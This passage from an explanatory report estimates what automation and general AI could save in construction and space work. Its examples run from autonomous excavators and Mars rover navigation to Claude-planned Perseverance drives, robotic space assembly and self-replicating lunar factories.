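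Gravis Robotics grew out of ETH Zurich in 2022. Its founders include Ryan Luke Johns and Dominic Jud, who both worked on the stone walls. The company trains its model in simulation on soils from soft clay to rocky ground. According to The Robot Report's *Gravis Robotics raises $200M for autonomous construction* (2026), the company says the same core software can drive a small excavator or one five times its size without custom reprogramming. It also claims up to 30% more output than human operators at their best. The output claim is hard to reconcile with the near-equal speeds in the university trials, although the product may have improved since then. The claim about reusing software is more plausible and matters more for set-up costs, since Kajima needed a new conversion when it used a different roller near Sendai.

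| Change | Work with written programs | Work with learned control |
|---|---|---|
| Another site, same kind of digging | Define routes and tune the machines' paths | Set the plan and approve the conditions |
| Another model of excavator | Convert and calibrate it | Fit the kit and check the model's performance |
| Trenches or boulders | Write and test a new planner | Train the model further and test it |
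| Electrical wiring | Develop a different machine | Develop or buy a different machine, train it and test it |

The savings are largest in the top two rows. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) explains that trenching uses the same excavator and often the same bucket, but requires control of an exact path and profile. More than two years after Bedrock's founding, its customer Haydon was still planning to test autonomous trenching. ENR reports that Bechtel had meanwhile used excavators from Built Robotics to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, so a more specialised product was ahead on that task.

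Learned control also moves much of the cost from the site to the developer. Bedrock has raised nearly $1 billion. If it spends all of that and each machine saves customers $100,000 a year after running costs, it will take about 10,000 machine-years for the savings to match the development cost. That is feasible for excavators, which dig on almost every building site. A model trained only to repair damaged gates would never earn back that much, so automating small jobs depends on models that learn most of what they need from other work.

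### How a general-purpose robot model turns words into movement

An excavator is already a multi-purpose machine because it can use different buckets, grippers and hammers. The indoor equivalent is a mobile robot with two arms. Engineers increasingly control such robots with a general-purpose robot model, also called a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements.

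Developers usually start with a model trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, so it can already recognise a screwdriver and connect the word to the picture. They then collect demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot's arms through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images, joint positions, instruction and movements. They train the model on these recordings until the movements it predicts are close to the person's.

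When the robot works by itself, the model receives the current images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cable on the tray", and produces a short burst of movement. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers for each moment, or 350 for one second at 50 moments a second. Some models produce these numbers one after another, as a chatbot does with words. Others start with random numbers and refine them together until they form a smooth movement. Motors carry out all or part of the burst, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. For a long job, the same model or a second one first divides the instruction into steps.

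This broad training helps with objects and places that are not in the demonstrations. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its robot model RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was trained mainly on robot data. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms. Its performance improved as the training data covered more homes, and with about a hundred it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. If building sites work the same way, a robot may need data from many sites before it can manage on a new one, but after that each further site should require little extra training.

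A long trial is a much harder test of whether such robots can do a day's work than a short film of one successful attempt. According to a sponsored headline in The Robot Report, six G2 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot completed 1,730 tasks during a 24-hour trial in a Shanghai convenience store. If all six worked throughout, each averaged about one task every five minutes. The count leaves out failures and help from staff, and a shop has level floors and stock in known places.

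### Robots with a human shape

A robot with legs and hands could in principle use the stairs, ladders and tools that builders already have. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology demonstrated part of this in 2018 with a humanoid called HRP-5P. In a mock-up of a house, the robot took a plasterboard panel from a stack, carried it to the wall and screwed it on without a person controlling it. The researchers had prepared it for that one job, so this was still narrow automation. A robot's shape determines which tasks it could do, but people still have to give it the skill for each one.

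Interest in humanoids has grown since then, partly because makers hope that one mass-produced robot could work in many trades. Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey sees them as a potential answer to the shortage of tradespeople. But when McKinsey partner Daniel Ahmoye described what had gone well on real sites, he named small robots for repetitive jobs such as layout, drilling, painting and bricklaying. He thought construction robotics as a whole was at an early stage.

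Contractors are trying more robots. In a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds, reported use of robots at any level rose 45% in a year, and the group running only pilot projects nearly tripled. These figures cover all types of robots, and a contractor who tests one layout robot counts as a user.

### The price of teaching one more task

A general-purpose robot model might lower the set-up cost of a small job. Suppose a contractor already has a suitable two-armed robot and wants it to plug factory-made cables into electrical cabinets. An operator records 200 three-minute demonstrations and spends another three minutes resetting the equipment each time. This takes 20 hours and costs $3,000 if the operator and robot together cost $150 an hour.

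Testing costs far more than teaching. To be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the contractor needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At six minutes each, including the reset, they take 300 hours and cost $45,000. Teaching and testing together then cost $48,000, just below the $50,000 at which three of the four jobs on the hypothetical solar plant were worth automating. If engineering made up a quarter of the cost of a $2 million custom machine, it would cost $500,000, and learned control would have cut that to about a tenth.

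That factor generously assumes that the robot becomes reliable after only 200 demonstrations and that its hardware is already on the site for other work. Automatic testing could lower the cost, but a new type of connector could require repeating some of the tests. The excavator companies also haven't shown savings of this size for a new task, as opposed to a new site. Still, a second task could cost far less than the first.

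### From digging to wiring

An electrician's work is harder to automate than digging, partly because it requires finer touch, which more demonstrations may not provide. Jud told The Robot Report that skilled excavator operators listen to the engine, feel vibrations and react to resistance in the hydraulics, and that Gravis gives its model similar signals. An excavator has only a few joints, and pressure sensors can measure the forces on them. An electrician can feel when a strand of wire has slipped out of a connector or a screw has started crookedly. The hand often blocks a camera's view of these faults, much as the bucket hid the rocks in the boulder trials. Touch sensors or plug-in connectors may help.

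Pipefitting also needs more accuracy than placing boulders. HEAP could place a boulder 13 cm from its target and correct for the error with the next one. A pipefitter cannot close a joint with a gap of that size, and a robot working behind a pipe or above a ceiling has to reach the joint without hitting anything else. Bedrock's machines can stop for people without losing much time because few people walk through an excavation. In a corridor that plumbers and plasterers also use, someone might pass every two minutes. If the robot lost 30 seconds each time, it would lose a quarter of its working day.

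Mistakes in wiring last longer than mistakes in digging. If an excavator leaves some soil behind, it can usually take another scoop. If a robot makes 20,000 electrical connections and gets 99.9% of them right, 20 are faulty. Measurements can find some of these, but a loose joint may pass its first test and overheat months later. Someone may therefore have to inspect every connection, unless the robot records enough about its work to show which ones are doubtful.

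Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. Kajima's engineers named unclear liability after an accident as an obstacle even for driverless rollers. On most commercial sites in the United States, a licensed electrician or contractor is responsible for the wiring, and the owner's insurer will want to know who pays after a fire. Suppose the electrician has to inspect each connection before signing for it. If making a connection takes ten minutes and inspecting it takes three, robots that made all the connections would let the electrician sign for 3.3 times as many. A more intelligent robot would not increase that number until the law allowed, and insurers accepted, the robot's own inspection.

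## Robots that explore and build in space

If a shortage of workers calls for general AI anywhere, it should be in space. Robots on the International Space Station would do work that otherwise takes astronauts' time. In 2021 NASA raised the price that companies pay for an hour of that time from $17,500 to $130,000, SpaceNews reported, while electricians who wire data centres cost about $63 an hour. Employers on Earth can also raise wages and wait for apprentices to train, but the station normally houses about seven people, whatever companies pay.

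### Expensive hours and slow signals

According to NASA's *Commercial and Marketing Pricing Policy*, the old price was subsidised to attract customers, while the new one reflects the full value of what the agency provides. The same price list charged $20,000 to bring a kilogram of cargo to the station, so an hour of labour cost as much as sending up 6.5 kg.

At these prices, a machine can pay for itself quickly. A 100 kg robot that costs $2 million to develop and $2 million to launch would break even after saving 31 hours of crew time. However, space hardware usually costs far more to develop, and every extra $10 million adds 77 hours to the break-even point.

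Teleoperation from Earth would save the crew's time without requiring an intelligent robot, but the signal delay limits where it works. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a controller sees the result of a command after about 2.6 seconds. Mars is 225 million km away on average, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there, and it can take more than 20. Fitting a connector might take 100 small corrections. Waiting for signals would add about four minutes to that job on the Moon, and nearly three days on Mars when the delay is 20 minutes each way.

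*Endurance* is a proposed lunar rover that would drive 2,000 km in four years, at about 1 km an hour. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) concludes that drivers on Earth could not maintain that speed, partly because there are too few satellites to relay radio signals. The rover would have to steer itself, both day and night.

### Apollo crews and Mars rovers

In *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2012) compared what people and robots had done on the Moon and Mars. The crew of Apollo 17 drove 35.7 km in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4 km. The six Apollo landings brought back 382 kg of samples from more than 2,000 places, while three Soviet robots brought back 0.32 kg from three places. China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 have since returned about 3.7 kg, about 1% of the Apollo total.

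Rovers have become faster since 2012. In October 2026 NASA's Perseverance broke Opportunity's final distance record after five and a half years on Mars, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover that distance. The averages below divide each rover's distance by its whole time on the surface.

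| Vehicle | Who drove | Distance | Time | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 17 rover | Astronauts on board | 35.7 km | 3 days | 11.9 km |
| Lunokhod 2, Moon, 1973 | Soviet controllers on Earth | 39 km | Under 5 months | At least 260 m |
| Opportunity, to 2011 | Mostly plans sent from Earth | 34.4 km | 8 years | 12 m |
| Perseverance, to October 2026 | Its own steering between points chosen on Earth | 45.2 km | 2,006 Martian days | 23 m |

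In the 1970s, Soviet controllers steering rovers on the Moon by television covered more than ten times as much ground per day as the best self-driving Mars rover. They could see where they were going with a delay of only a few seconds. However, Mars rovers are not meant to cover ground quickly, and they spend many days examining a single rock.

Crawford also cited Steve Squyres, who led the science for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. Squyres thought a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect Martian day in less than a minute, a ratio of about 1,500. The advantage was smaller in a field test in the Canadian Arctic, where a person in a spacesuit was 10 to 100 times as productive per hour as a rover controlled from California. The rover's operators did not have to wait as long as they would for Mars, so waiting time probably accounts for part of the factor of 1,500.

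Astronauts cost more than robots. Crawford put the cost of Apollo at $175 billion in 2011 dollars, 70 times that of NASA's Curiosity rover. Per landing site, Apollo cost only 12 times as much, and he argued that its crews' advantage in productivity was greater than that. He also pointed out that rovers had become more expensive, from $374 million for a small one in 1997 to $2.5 billion for Curiosity, although his opponents had expected the price to fall.

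Crawford's count of scientific papers allows a rougher test. Per day on the surface, Apollo had produced more than 1,000 times as many papers as Spirit and Opportunity. But the two rovers had worked for a combined 5,162 days and the Apollo crews for only 12.5, so Apollo's lead in total papers could be as small as 2.4 times. If Apollo's full cost is counted, the rovers may have produced 70 times as many papers per dollar. Crawford preferred to count only the $2.1 billion spent on Apollo's science, since the rest was spent for Cold War political reasons. By that measure, Apollo and the rovers produced about the same number of papers per dollar. His argument is therefore useful to scientists who can join a mission that someone else is paying for, but a government paying for the whole mission should count its full cost.

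Crewed missions also put lives at risk. NASA lost the Spirit rover after it got stuck in sand, but the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, and the crew of Apollo 13 barely got home. Much of the cost of a crewed mission comes from preventing such accidents and from carrying air, food and a rocket for the return journey. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) suggests that a robot might soon produce as much value per hour as a person while costing far less, which would weaken the case for sending people to do science. It also argues that construction and industry in space would still advance much faster with people there, but gives no measurements of the difference.

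### How Perseverance chooses its path

Perseverance steers with a program called AutoNav, which works in a cycle:

1. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead. The rover turns the pair of images into a map of heights.
2. The program considers 1,694 paths, each about 6 m long. Every path combines one of 14 turns on the spot with one of 11 curves, followed by another of 11 curves, because the rover cannot steer while it is moving forward.
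3. It predicts where the wheels would end up, and rejects paths on which the rover would tilt too far or scrape its belly on a rock.
4. The rover drives a short distance along the best path. Since its wheels slip, it compares new pictures with earlier ones to calculate how far it has really moved.

*MLNav* (2022) found in simulations that a model trained on data could make a rover's search for a path much more efficient. NASA's Perseverance rover calculates its path while its wheels are turning. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, put its possible top speed at 120 m an hour, compared with 20 m for Curiosity, in *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*.

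Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), who operate the Perseverance rover, write in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that by September 2024 it had covered 75% of its distance while finding its own way around obstacles. Reports often credit AutoNav with more than 90% of the rover's driving, but that figure includes another 15% from drives on which the rover mapped the ground without using the map to judge whether the path was safe.

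People still decide where the rover goes and what it does there. They plot a series of waypoints on pictures taken from orbit and mark zones to avoid. NASA has explained that AutoNav recognises large rocks and steep slopes but not sand, so people have to mark it. They also choose which rocks to study and plan the work of the arm and the drill. In 2022 a day's planning took about six hours, according to Kivrak, a student who took part.

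The robotics team is large for a single rover. Verma and colleagues report that ten departures in February 2024 reduced it by 17.2%, which implies about 58 members beforehand. Although some of them worked on the drill or a small helicopter, the team was much larger than the one at Naruse Dam, where three controllers ran 14 machines. On Mars, self-steering has mainly saved time, because the rover doesn't have to stop and wait for instructions from Earth.

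In March 2024 the rover reached ground where AutoNav could not find a safe path. For two months, people planned each drive only as far as they could see in the rover's pictures. The rover averaged 43 m per driving day, a third of its average with AutoNav, though the harder ground probably explains part of the difference. Meanwhile, engineers relaxed several safety margins, such as the maximum tilt and the clearance under the belly. They tested later increases in the tilt limit in thousands of simulated drives. As one would expect with narrow automation, the new ground required new engineering, but this was mostly changing settings, so the set-up took modest effort.

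Uncertainty about its own position also limited the rover. Its position estimate could drift by up to 35 m on a long drive, and the rover then stopped and waited a day or more for people to locate it. Since February 2026, a new program has matched the rover's pictures with maps from orbit in about two minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). In tests on 264 earlier stops, it found the right place every time. This single-purpose program removes one of the waits that make rovers so much slower than people.

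Another narrow program, Target Wizard, cut the work on a rock from three planning cycles to two. Before grinding a rock's surface, engineers must check that the arm, drill and instruments will fit around it. These checks used to take hours, and the team set aside a whole planning cycle for them. Target Wizard now does most of them in seconds.

According to Verma and colleagues' figures, the rover drove for only 333 hours in its first 1,265 Martian days, or about 16 minutes a day, which is 1% of its time. AI that could choose rocks and plan the arm's work on the spot might therefore speed up the mission far more than improvements to its driving would. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes a smaller step, a model that estimates from pictures how easily the rover can cross different ground. It would work alongside the existing checks for rocks and slopes.

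### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Claude did the job of the people who draw the waypoints. Engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. It then used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in a programming language used only for Mars rovers.

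The engineers ran the commands through the simulator they use every day, which checked more than 500,000 variables. The drivers also changed the route slightly, dividing it more finely in a narrow corridor because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. JPL's article credits the AI with planning "without the input of human route planners", which is fully true only of the route before the drivers changed it and sent it to Mars.

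The engineers estimated that Claude would halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm this, and Anthropic gives no figure for the time spent preparing the data. The effect on the mission also depends on how much of the planning day is spent on the route. If the route took two of the six planning hours, halving that would save one hour, and the rover would still receive its instructions once a day. The saving could still help the team, because route planners train half-time for up to a year, longer than anyone else on the team, and until early 2024 one of them left about every six months.

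AutoNav still helped the rover around obstacles between the waypoints. Claude did the route planning, which had previously required specialists, and nobody had to build a separate machine for it. For this kind of task, an existing general-purpose model reduced the set-up work without being general AI.

### Assembling the space station

NASA and its partners have assembled and maintained the International Space Station largely with people in spacesuits. Harwood (2026), in *Astronauts remove failed antenna*, counted 282 spacewalks by 18 August 2026, totalling 74 days, 10 hours and 44 minutes. That is 1,787 hours, or about 3,570 hours of labour if two people went out each time. The total includes repairs and upgrades as well as assembly, and NASA considers spacewalking crews indispensable for both.

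The labour total is small for a structure of 420 tonnes. The station has 43 modules and other elements, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. Workers on Earth built and tested these large pieces, so astronauts mainly had to join them together. The method is similar to building a data centre from prefabricated rooms, but there is even more reason to keep work off the site in space.

At NASA's 2021 prices, 3,570 hours of crew time would cost $464 million, and launching 420 tonnes would cost $8.4 billion. Robots that did all the spacewalks at no cost would have saved about 5% of the total. The actual costs differed because shuttle flights had different prices and spacewalks require preparation and equipment. Even if an hour of spacewalking cost five times NASA's listed price for crew time, the labour would cost just over a quarter as much as the launches.

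Launches also affected the International Space Station's schedule more than assembly speed did. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, no shuttle flew until July 2005, and the next large section of the station's frame did not go up until September 2006. Faster assembly robots would not have shortened this delay, because the parts had not been launched.

The work that remains in 2026 is more varied. In June two astronauts replaced a failed wrist joint on the station's robot arm, which took 7 hours and 20 minutes according to Spacefacts. *'1 more step'* (2026) describes how a crew assembled the mounting hardware for a new solar array by hand on 6 August. On 18 August another pair removed a broken antenna but ran out of time to install the spare. The new solar arrays did not leave Earth until October.

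A robot able to do any of these jobs would save crew time, but perhaps not enough to pay for its development. Five spacewalks of six and a half hours by two people cost $8.5 million at NASA's price. NASA sent a humanoid robot called Robonaut 2 to the station in 2011. It did simple jobs indoors, developed electrical faults and returned to Earth in 2018 without having worked outside. A mass-produced robot already developed for Earth would be more likely to save more than it cost, although engineers would need to adapt it to vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures.

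### Robots that build with identical blocks

Engineers on the ARMADAS project, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, designed their structure so that fairly simple robots could build it. In *Ultra-light, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials*, Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which three robots assembled 256 identical blocks into a shelter about the size of a shed.

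Each block is an open frame of plastic reinforced with carbon fibre. It is 30 cm across and weighs about 290 g, calculated from its density. One robot carried a block over the structure, walking like an inchworm. A second took the block and put it in place. A third climbed through the inside of the structure and turned the fasteners that join each block to its neighbours.

Each step took a robot from one block to the next, so it could track its position by counting steps, without navigation cameras. Perseverance needs maps, pictures and a separate program to track its position. The robots' commands were also simple, such as a step forward, a step up or a quarter turn. Engineers wrote the construction plan by hand and checked it for collisions in a simulator.

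The shape of the standard parts at Ames also corrected the robots' placement errors, whereas a bricklayer or a robot like Monumental's has to see and judge such errors. The second robot could put a block down as much as 1.8 cm out of position. Guides on the third robot then slid into the frame and pulled the block to within 0.1 mm. Because every block had the same guides, small errors did not accumulate as the structure grew.

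The build took 4.2 days of running time, or about 24 minutes a block. The robots needed human help, and Gregg and colleagues counted every mechanical fault and every time somebody had to touch a robot to get it going again.

| Work | Actions | Faults | Repairs by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying blocks | 14,185 | 218 | 118 |
| Placing blocks | 478 | 10 | 7 |
| Climbing inside the frame | 711 | 46 | 30 |
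| Joining faces | 596 | 33 | 7 |
| Total | 15,970 | 307 | 162 |

About 99% of actions needed no human intervention, but someone still had to step in every 37 minutes on average, not counting communication faults and tangled cables. People also loaded every block onto the carrying robot and occasionally swapped the climbing robot for a spare while they serviced it. If an astronaut had made the 162 repairs in ten minutes each, the time would have cost $3.5 million at NASA's price, compared with $1.5 million to launch the 75 kg structure to the station.

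To build the same shelter with only one repair by hand, the robots would need to succeed more than 99.99% of the time. This looks like a mechanical reliability problem. Many of the faults came from a cracked strut and slipping belts, which the engineers have since redesigned, and repeating the failed movement fixed others. An onboard program could learn when to try again without having any other general ability.

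The saving could be large if the robots become reliable enough. Two astronauts placing a block every 24 minutes would cost about $100,000 per block, while launching the block would cost less than $6,000. Having astronauts assemble a large structure from such small pieces would therefore be too expensive. The station's builders launched large modules instead, but a frame for a very large telescope or antenna may not fit into any rocket. In that case, robots would make a new kind of structure possible, which matters more than building existing kinds faster.

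However, finished blocks weigh only about 10 kg per cubic metre, so they would fill a rocket's cargo space long before they reached its weight limit. Rockets would have to carry the faces flat, and robots would have to assemble them into blocks in orbit, a job that people did before the test. The frame also has no wiring, pipes or airtight walls. Gregg, the project's chief engineer, told Construction Dive that it is very hard to make robots work reliably in places as disorderly as a typical building site. Identical blocks avoid that difficulty for the frame, but the equipment inside it will still differ from one structure to another.

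### Construction in orbit and on the Moon in 2026

In 2024 NASA cancelled OSAM-1, the most ambitious American test of robotic assembly in orbit, because of technical problems, delays and rising costs. The spacecraft was to refuel an old satellite and then use a robot arm to assemble a 3 m antenna from seven pieces. Robot arms do move modules and cargo at the American-led and Chinese space stations, but astronauts still assembled the mounts for the newest solar arrays by hand.

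Construction on the Moon has not begun, and nobody has walked there since December 1972. In 2022 NASA gave the Texas company ICON a $57 million contract to develop machines that could build roads and landing pads from lunar soil, and China plans to test brickmaking with its Chang'e 8 mission near the end of the decade. In a 2025 project summary, NASA said the ARMADAS frames might replace steel reinforcement in a lunar concrete. The project's robots were still being demonstrated on Earth at that time.

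Delivery to the Moon costs far more than delivery to the station. Astrobotic, an American company that builds lunar landers, has advertised a price of $1.2 million per kilogram. At that price, the 75 kg shelter would cost $90 million to deliver, and a one-tonne excavator would cost $1.2 billion. General AI would not make the excavator lighter, but it could reduce the number of people who have to go, along with their air, food and living quarters. This may be the largest saving it could bring to a lunar base. Teleoperation could provide part of the same saving now, since controllers on Earth cost much less than astronauts and have to wait only 2.6 seconds for a signal to travel to the Moon and back.

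Power also limits where the AI can run. Perseverance's nuclear generator supplied about 110 watts at launch, while a single modern AI chip can use several hundred. A large model on Earth could help control a machine on the Moon, but its commands to Mars would be delayed as much as a human driver's. The rover's own computers are based on hardware from 1997, because it survives radiation. Small models trained for particular decisions are therefore easier to put on a rover than general AI. Driving itself takes little energy. In one year, it used less than half as much as the rover wasted, which was about 5% of the generator's output. The waste came mainly from cautious plans and activities that finished early.

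When JPL laid off 570 employees and contractors in February 2024, the Perseverance team cancelled that day's operations and suspended some longer-term work. Verma and colleagues report that former team members returned from other projects but needed about five weeks to requalify. The layoffs left the mission temporarily short of skilled people. Either a stable budget or AI that took over part of their work would have eased the shortage.

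On the Moon, using local materials may save more than using fewer workers. The 2016 paper on space development cites an estimate by Spudis and Lavoie that an outpost based on lunar resources would cost less than one launched entirely from Earth. Digging and processing those materials requires heavy equipment and a lot of power before it reduces the cargo launched from Earth, so some proposals have lunar factories make most of their own machines.

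## Proposals for industry that expands itself, on the Moon and on Earth

A lunar factory that made its own machines would need few deliveries from Earth. If those machines then built more factories, output could grow for decades without more workers. Some researchers expect the same growth on Earth once AI can run robots. The claim that general AI is necessary is strongest for proposals like these, because there would be no people to do the jobs that are hard to automate.

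### NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the design. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would take a year to unpack and set up. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components each working year, enough for one copy.

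Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Chemical plants separate the soil into useful elements, and other machines cast parts from metal or molten rock and finish them with lasers. Robots assemble the parts, carry the new machines to the edge of the factory and install them under a growing roof of solar cells.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 15–76 |
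| Solar roof | 22 |
| Machines that make parts | 0.1–20 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Everything else | 5–6 |

The estimated total ranges from 63 to 146 tonnes, and the group called its numbers crude. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the chemistry and part-making, not the robots.

The group wrote that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years. Its growth table shows that these are working years, equal to 20 calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The group also assumed that all existing factories work together on each new copy, so that 1,000 of them finish one in a thousandth of a year. If each factory built only its own copies, there would be 512 factories after 20 calendar years, making 51,200 tonnes a year. Reaching a million tonnes a year would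 then take about 30 calendar years.

To copy itself without help, a factory must be able to make every part it contains. Engineers call this full closure. Each missing part requires another machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 100 kinds of part, and making each kind requires 0.8 new kinds on average. The list of parts grows by 80, then 64, then 51 and so on, until it reaches 500. If each kind requires 0.95 new ones, the list reaches 2,000, and if each requires one or more, it never stops growing.

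The last few materials are also the hardest to get. The group calculated that a factory could obtain over 90% of its material, by weight, by processing 2 to 14 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. Obtaining all of it would take 45 kg of soil per kilogram for a factory designed around 18 common elements, and almost 3,000 kg for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. The group therefore suggested that Earth could keep supplying the most difficult 5–10%, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which engineers called "vitamin parts".

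Vitamin parts, which the factories can't make themselves, are cheap to send to one factory but become expensive when there are hundreds. If they made up 4% of each copy, the lowest share in the studies the group cited, the 512 factories would need about 2,000 tonnes of them a year. Delivering them would cost $2.5 trillion a year at Astrobotic's advertised price of $1.2 million per kilogram, and $25 billion even at a hundredth of that price.

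The group mainly described a factory that ran entirely by itself, with a central computer that had to handle emergencies and other unexpected events. It estimated that a complete description of the factory would take up 272 gigabits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card. Memory is therefore no longer an obstacle, but handling unexpected events still is. NASA's block-building robots at Ames handled only one kind of block, and somebody still had to touch them every 37 minutes on average. The 1980 group also allowed for people to control the machines from Earth, or for a crew to live in the factory and help it reproduce. A self-copying factory therefore does not strictly require general AI if people supply the judgement.

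### Starting with 12 tonnes and operators on Earth

Three decades later, engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with much less equipment. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) called for landing 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots. This equipment could not copy itself. It would use poor lunar alloys to build cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Those would build better ones, and so on until the sixth generation could make everything it needed.

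One proposal describes its robots' intelligence by comparing it with that of animals, following the roboticist Hans Moravec. A "lizard" robot recognises objects and uses them to guide its movements. A "mouse" robot also learns from success and failure, and a "monkey" robot has a mental model of the world and of others in it.

| Generation | Who controls the robots | Intelligence | Sent from Earth |
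|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth or a crew nearby | Insect | Complete machines |
| 2 | Operators on Earth | Lizard | Electronics and assembly robots |
| 3 | Operators, with trials of autonomy | Lizard | 10% of electronics, mainly chips |
| 4 | The robots, under close supervision | Mouse | 5% of electronics |
| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | Mouse | 1% of electronics |
| 6 | The robots, almost alone | Monkey | Nothing |

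In the slower of two scenarios, a total of 12 tonnes landed from Earth grows into 156 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, with 60 human-like robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. At Astrobotic's price, delivery would cost $14 billion for the slower scenario and $49 billion for the faster one, compared with $120 billion for the 100-tonne seed. Metzger and colleagues estimated only about $0.5 billion for the 12 tonnes, but that covers just the launch into low Earth orbit.

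Their estimate does not include the cost of the operators. A robot that works 70% of the time, with one operator at a time, needs about three operators on 40-hour weeks. Sixty robots would therefore need about 180 people, who would cost $18 million a year at $100,000 each. For 100,000 robots, it would take about 300,000 people and $30 billion a year. Teleoperation could therefore be enough to start a lunar industry, but autonomy becomes important for a large one. Autonomy is also needed in the asteroid belt, where signals take too long for an operator on Earth to control the robots.

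It is less clear whether that autonomy has to be general AI. Metzger and colleagues wrote that the start-up phase requires only mouse-level robots, although their table lists monkey-level ones for the last generation. This animal scale measures how a robot learns, but not how much help it still needs. The excavator that learned to dig out boulders from rewards in training already partly meets their definition of mouse-level, yet it failed in 30% of its trials. Metzger and colleagues also expected robots to build lithography machines, which print computer chips and are among the most complicated machines people make. A mouse-level robot could do that only if engineers on Earth designed every step and solved any problems that came up.

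Speed depended more on the printers than on the robots. The commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg of parts an hour. At that rate, one generation might need ten years to make the next. Robots that worked at a third of the expected speed would add only six to eight years to the programme. Metzger and colleagues suggested printing moulds and casting identical parts in them, which is faster and requires no intelligence.

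They considered a human presence highly desirable in the early stages but not essential. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* later estimated that a lunar outpost and the development of the industrial hardware would together cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station, with about 22% going to the outpost.

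### An economy that builds its own workers

On Earth, the raw materials and factories are already in place, but people are in short supply. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that general AI would remove that limit. He reasons that AI that can do every job people do remotely could also run robots, and that robot labour would be cheap. Industry could then build its own workers along with its machines, and physical output would double roughly every year.

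The first step is stronger than it may sound, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. People have handled radioactive material, built structures under the sea and performed surgery this way. An AI that could do all remote work could by definition replace those operators. But the robot's hands and sensors would still limit what the AI could do, and no operator has yet wired a data centre using a remotely controlled robot.

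For the second step, Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, not counting repairs and the cost of running the AI. Even if the price is tripled to allow for those, it pays for itself in 18 weeks, so the conclusion depends on whether the robot can do the whole job, not on its exact price.

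The third step uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow. A small invented economy shows how the calculation works.

Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines. Each can either produce two tonnes of steel or build two new machines in a year, and each new machine takes one tonne of steel. If 50 machines produce steel and 50 build machines, they make 100 tonnes of steel and use all of it to build 100 new machines, so the economy doubles in a year. This is the fastest balanced growth, because no steel is left over and no builder runs short of it.

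With many industries, the calculation finds the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies *x* = *Ax* + *gBx*. Here *x* is the output of each industry, the matrix *A* contains the inputs that production uses up, and the matrix *B* contains the equipment each industry needs to produce one unit a year. In the example, steel belongs in *A*, machines belong in *B*, and *g* is 1, or 100% a year.

Now suppose each machine needs a human operator and there are only 100 operators. Any machines beyond the first 100 would stand idle, so the owners would consume what the first 100 produce instead of building more. Binder thinks this is why today's economies reinvest so little. If the machines can also build robot operators, growth continues. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

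| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Operators cost nothing | 100% | 12 months |
| A robot operator adds 1% to the cost of a machine | 99% | 12 months |
| A robot operator adds 10% | 91% | 13 months |
| Operators cost nothing, but new machines take an extra year to enter service | 62% | 17 months |
| Operators cost nothing, but half of output goes to consumers | 50% | 21 months |

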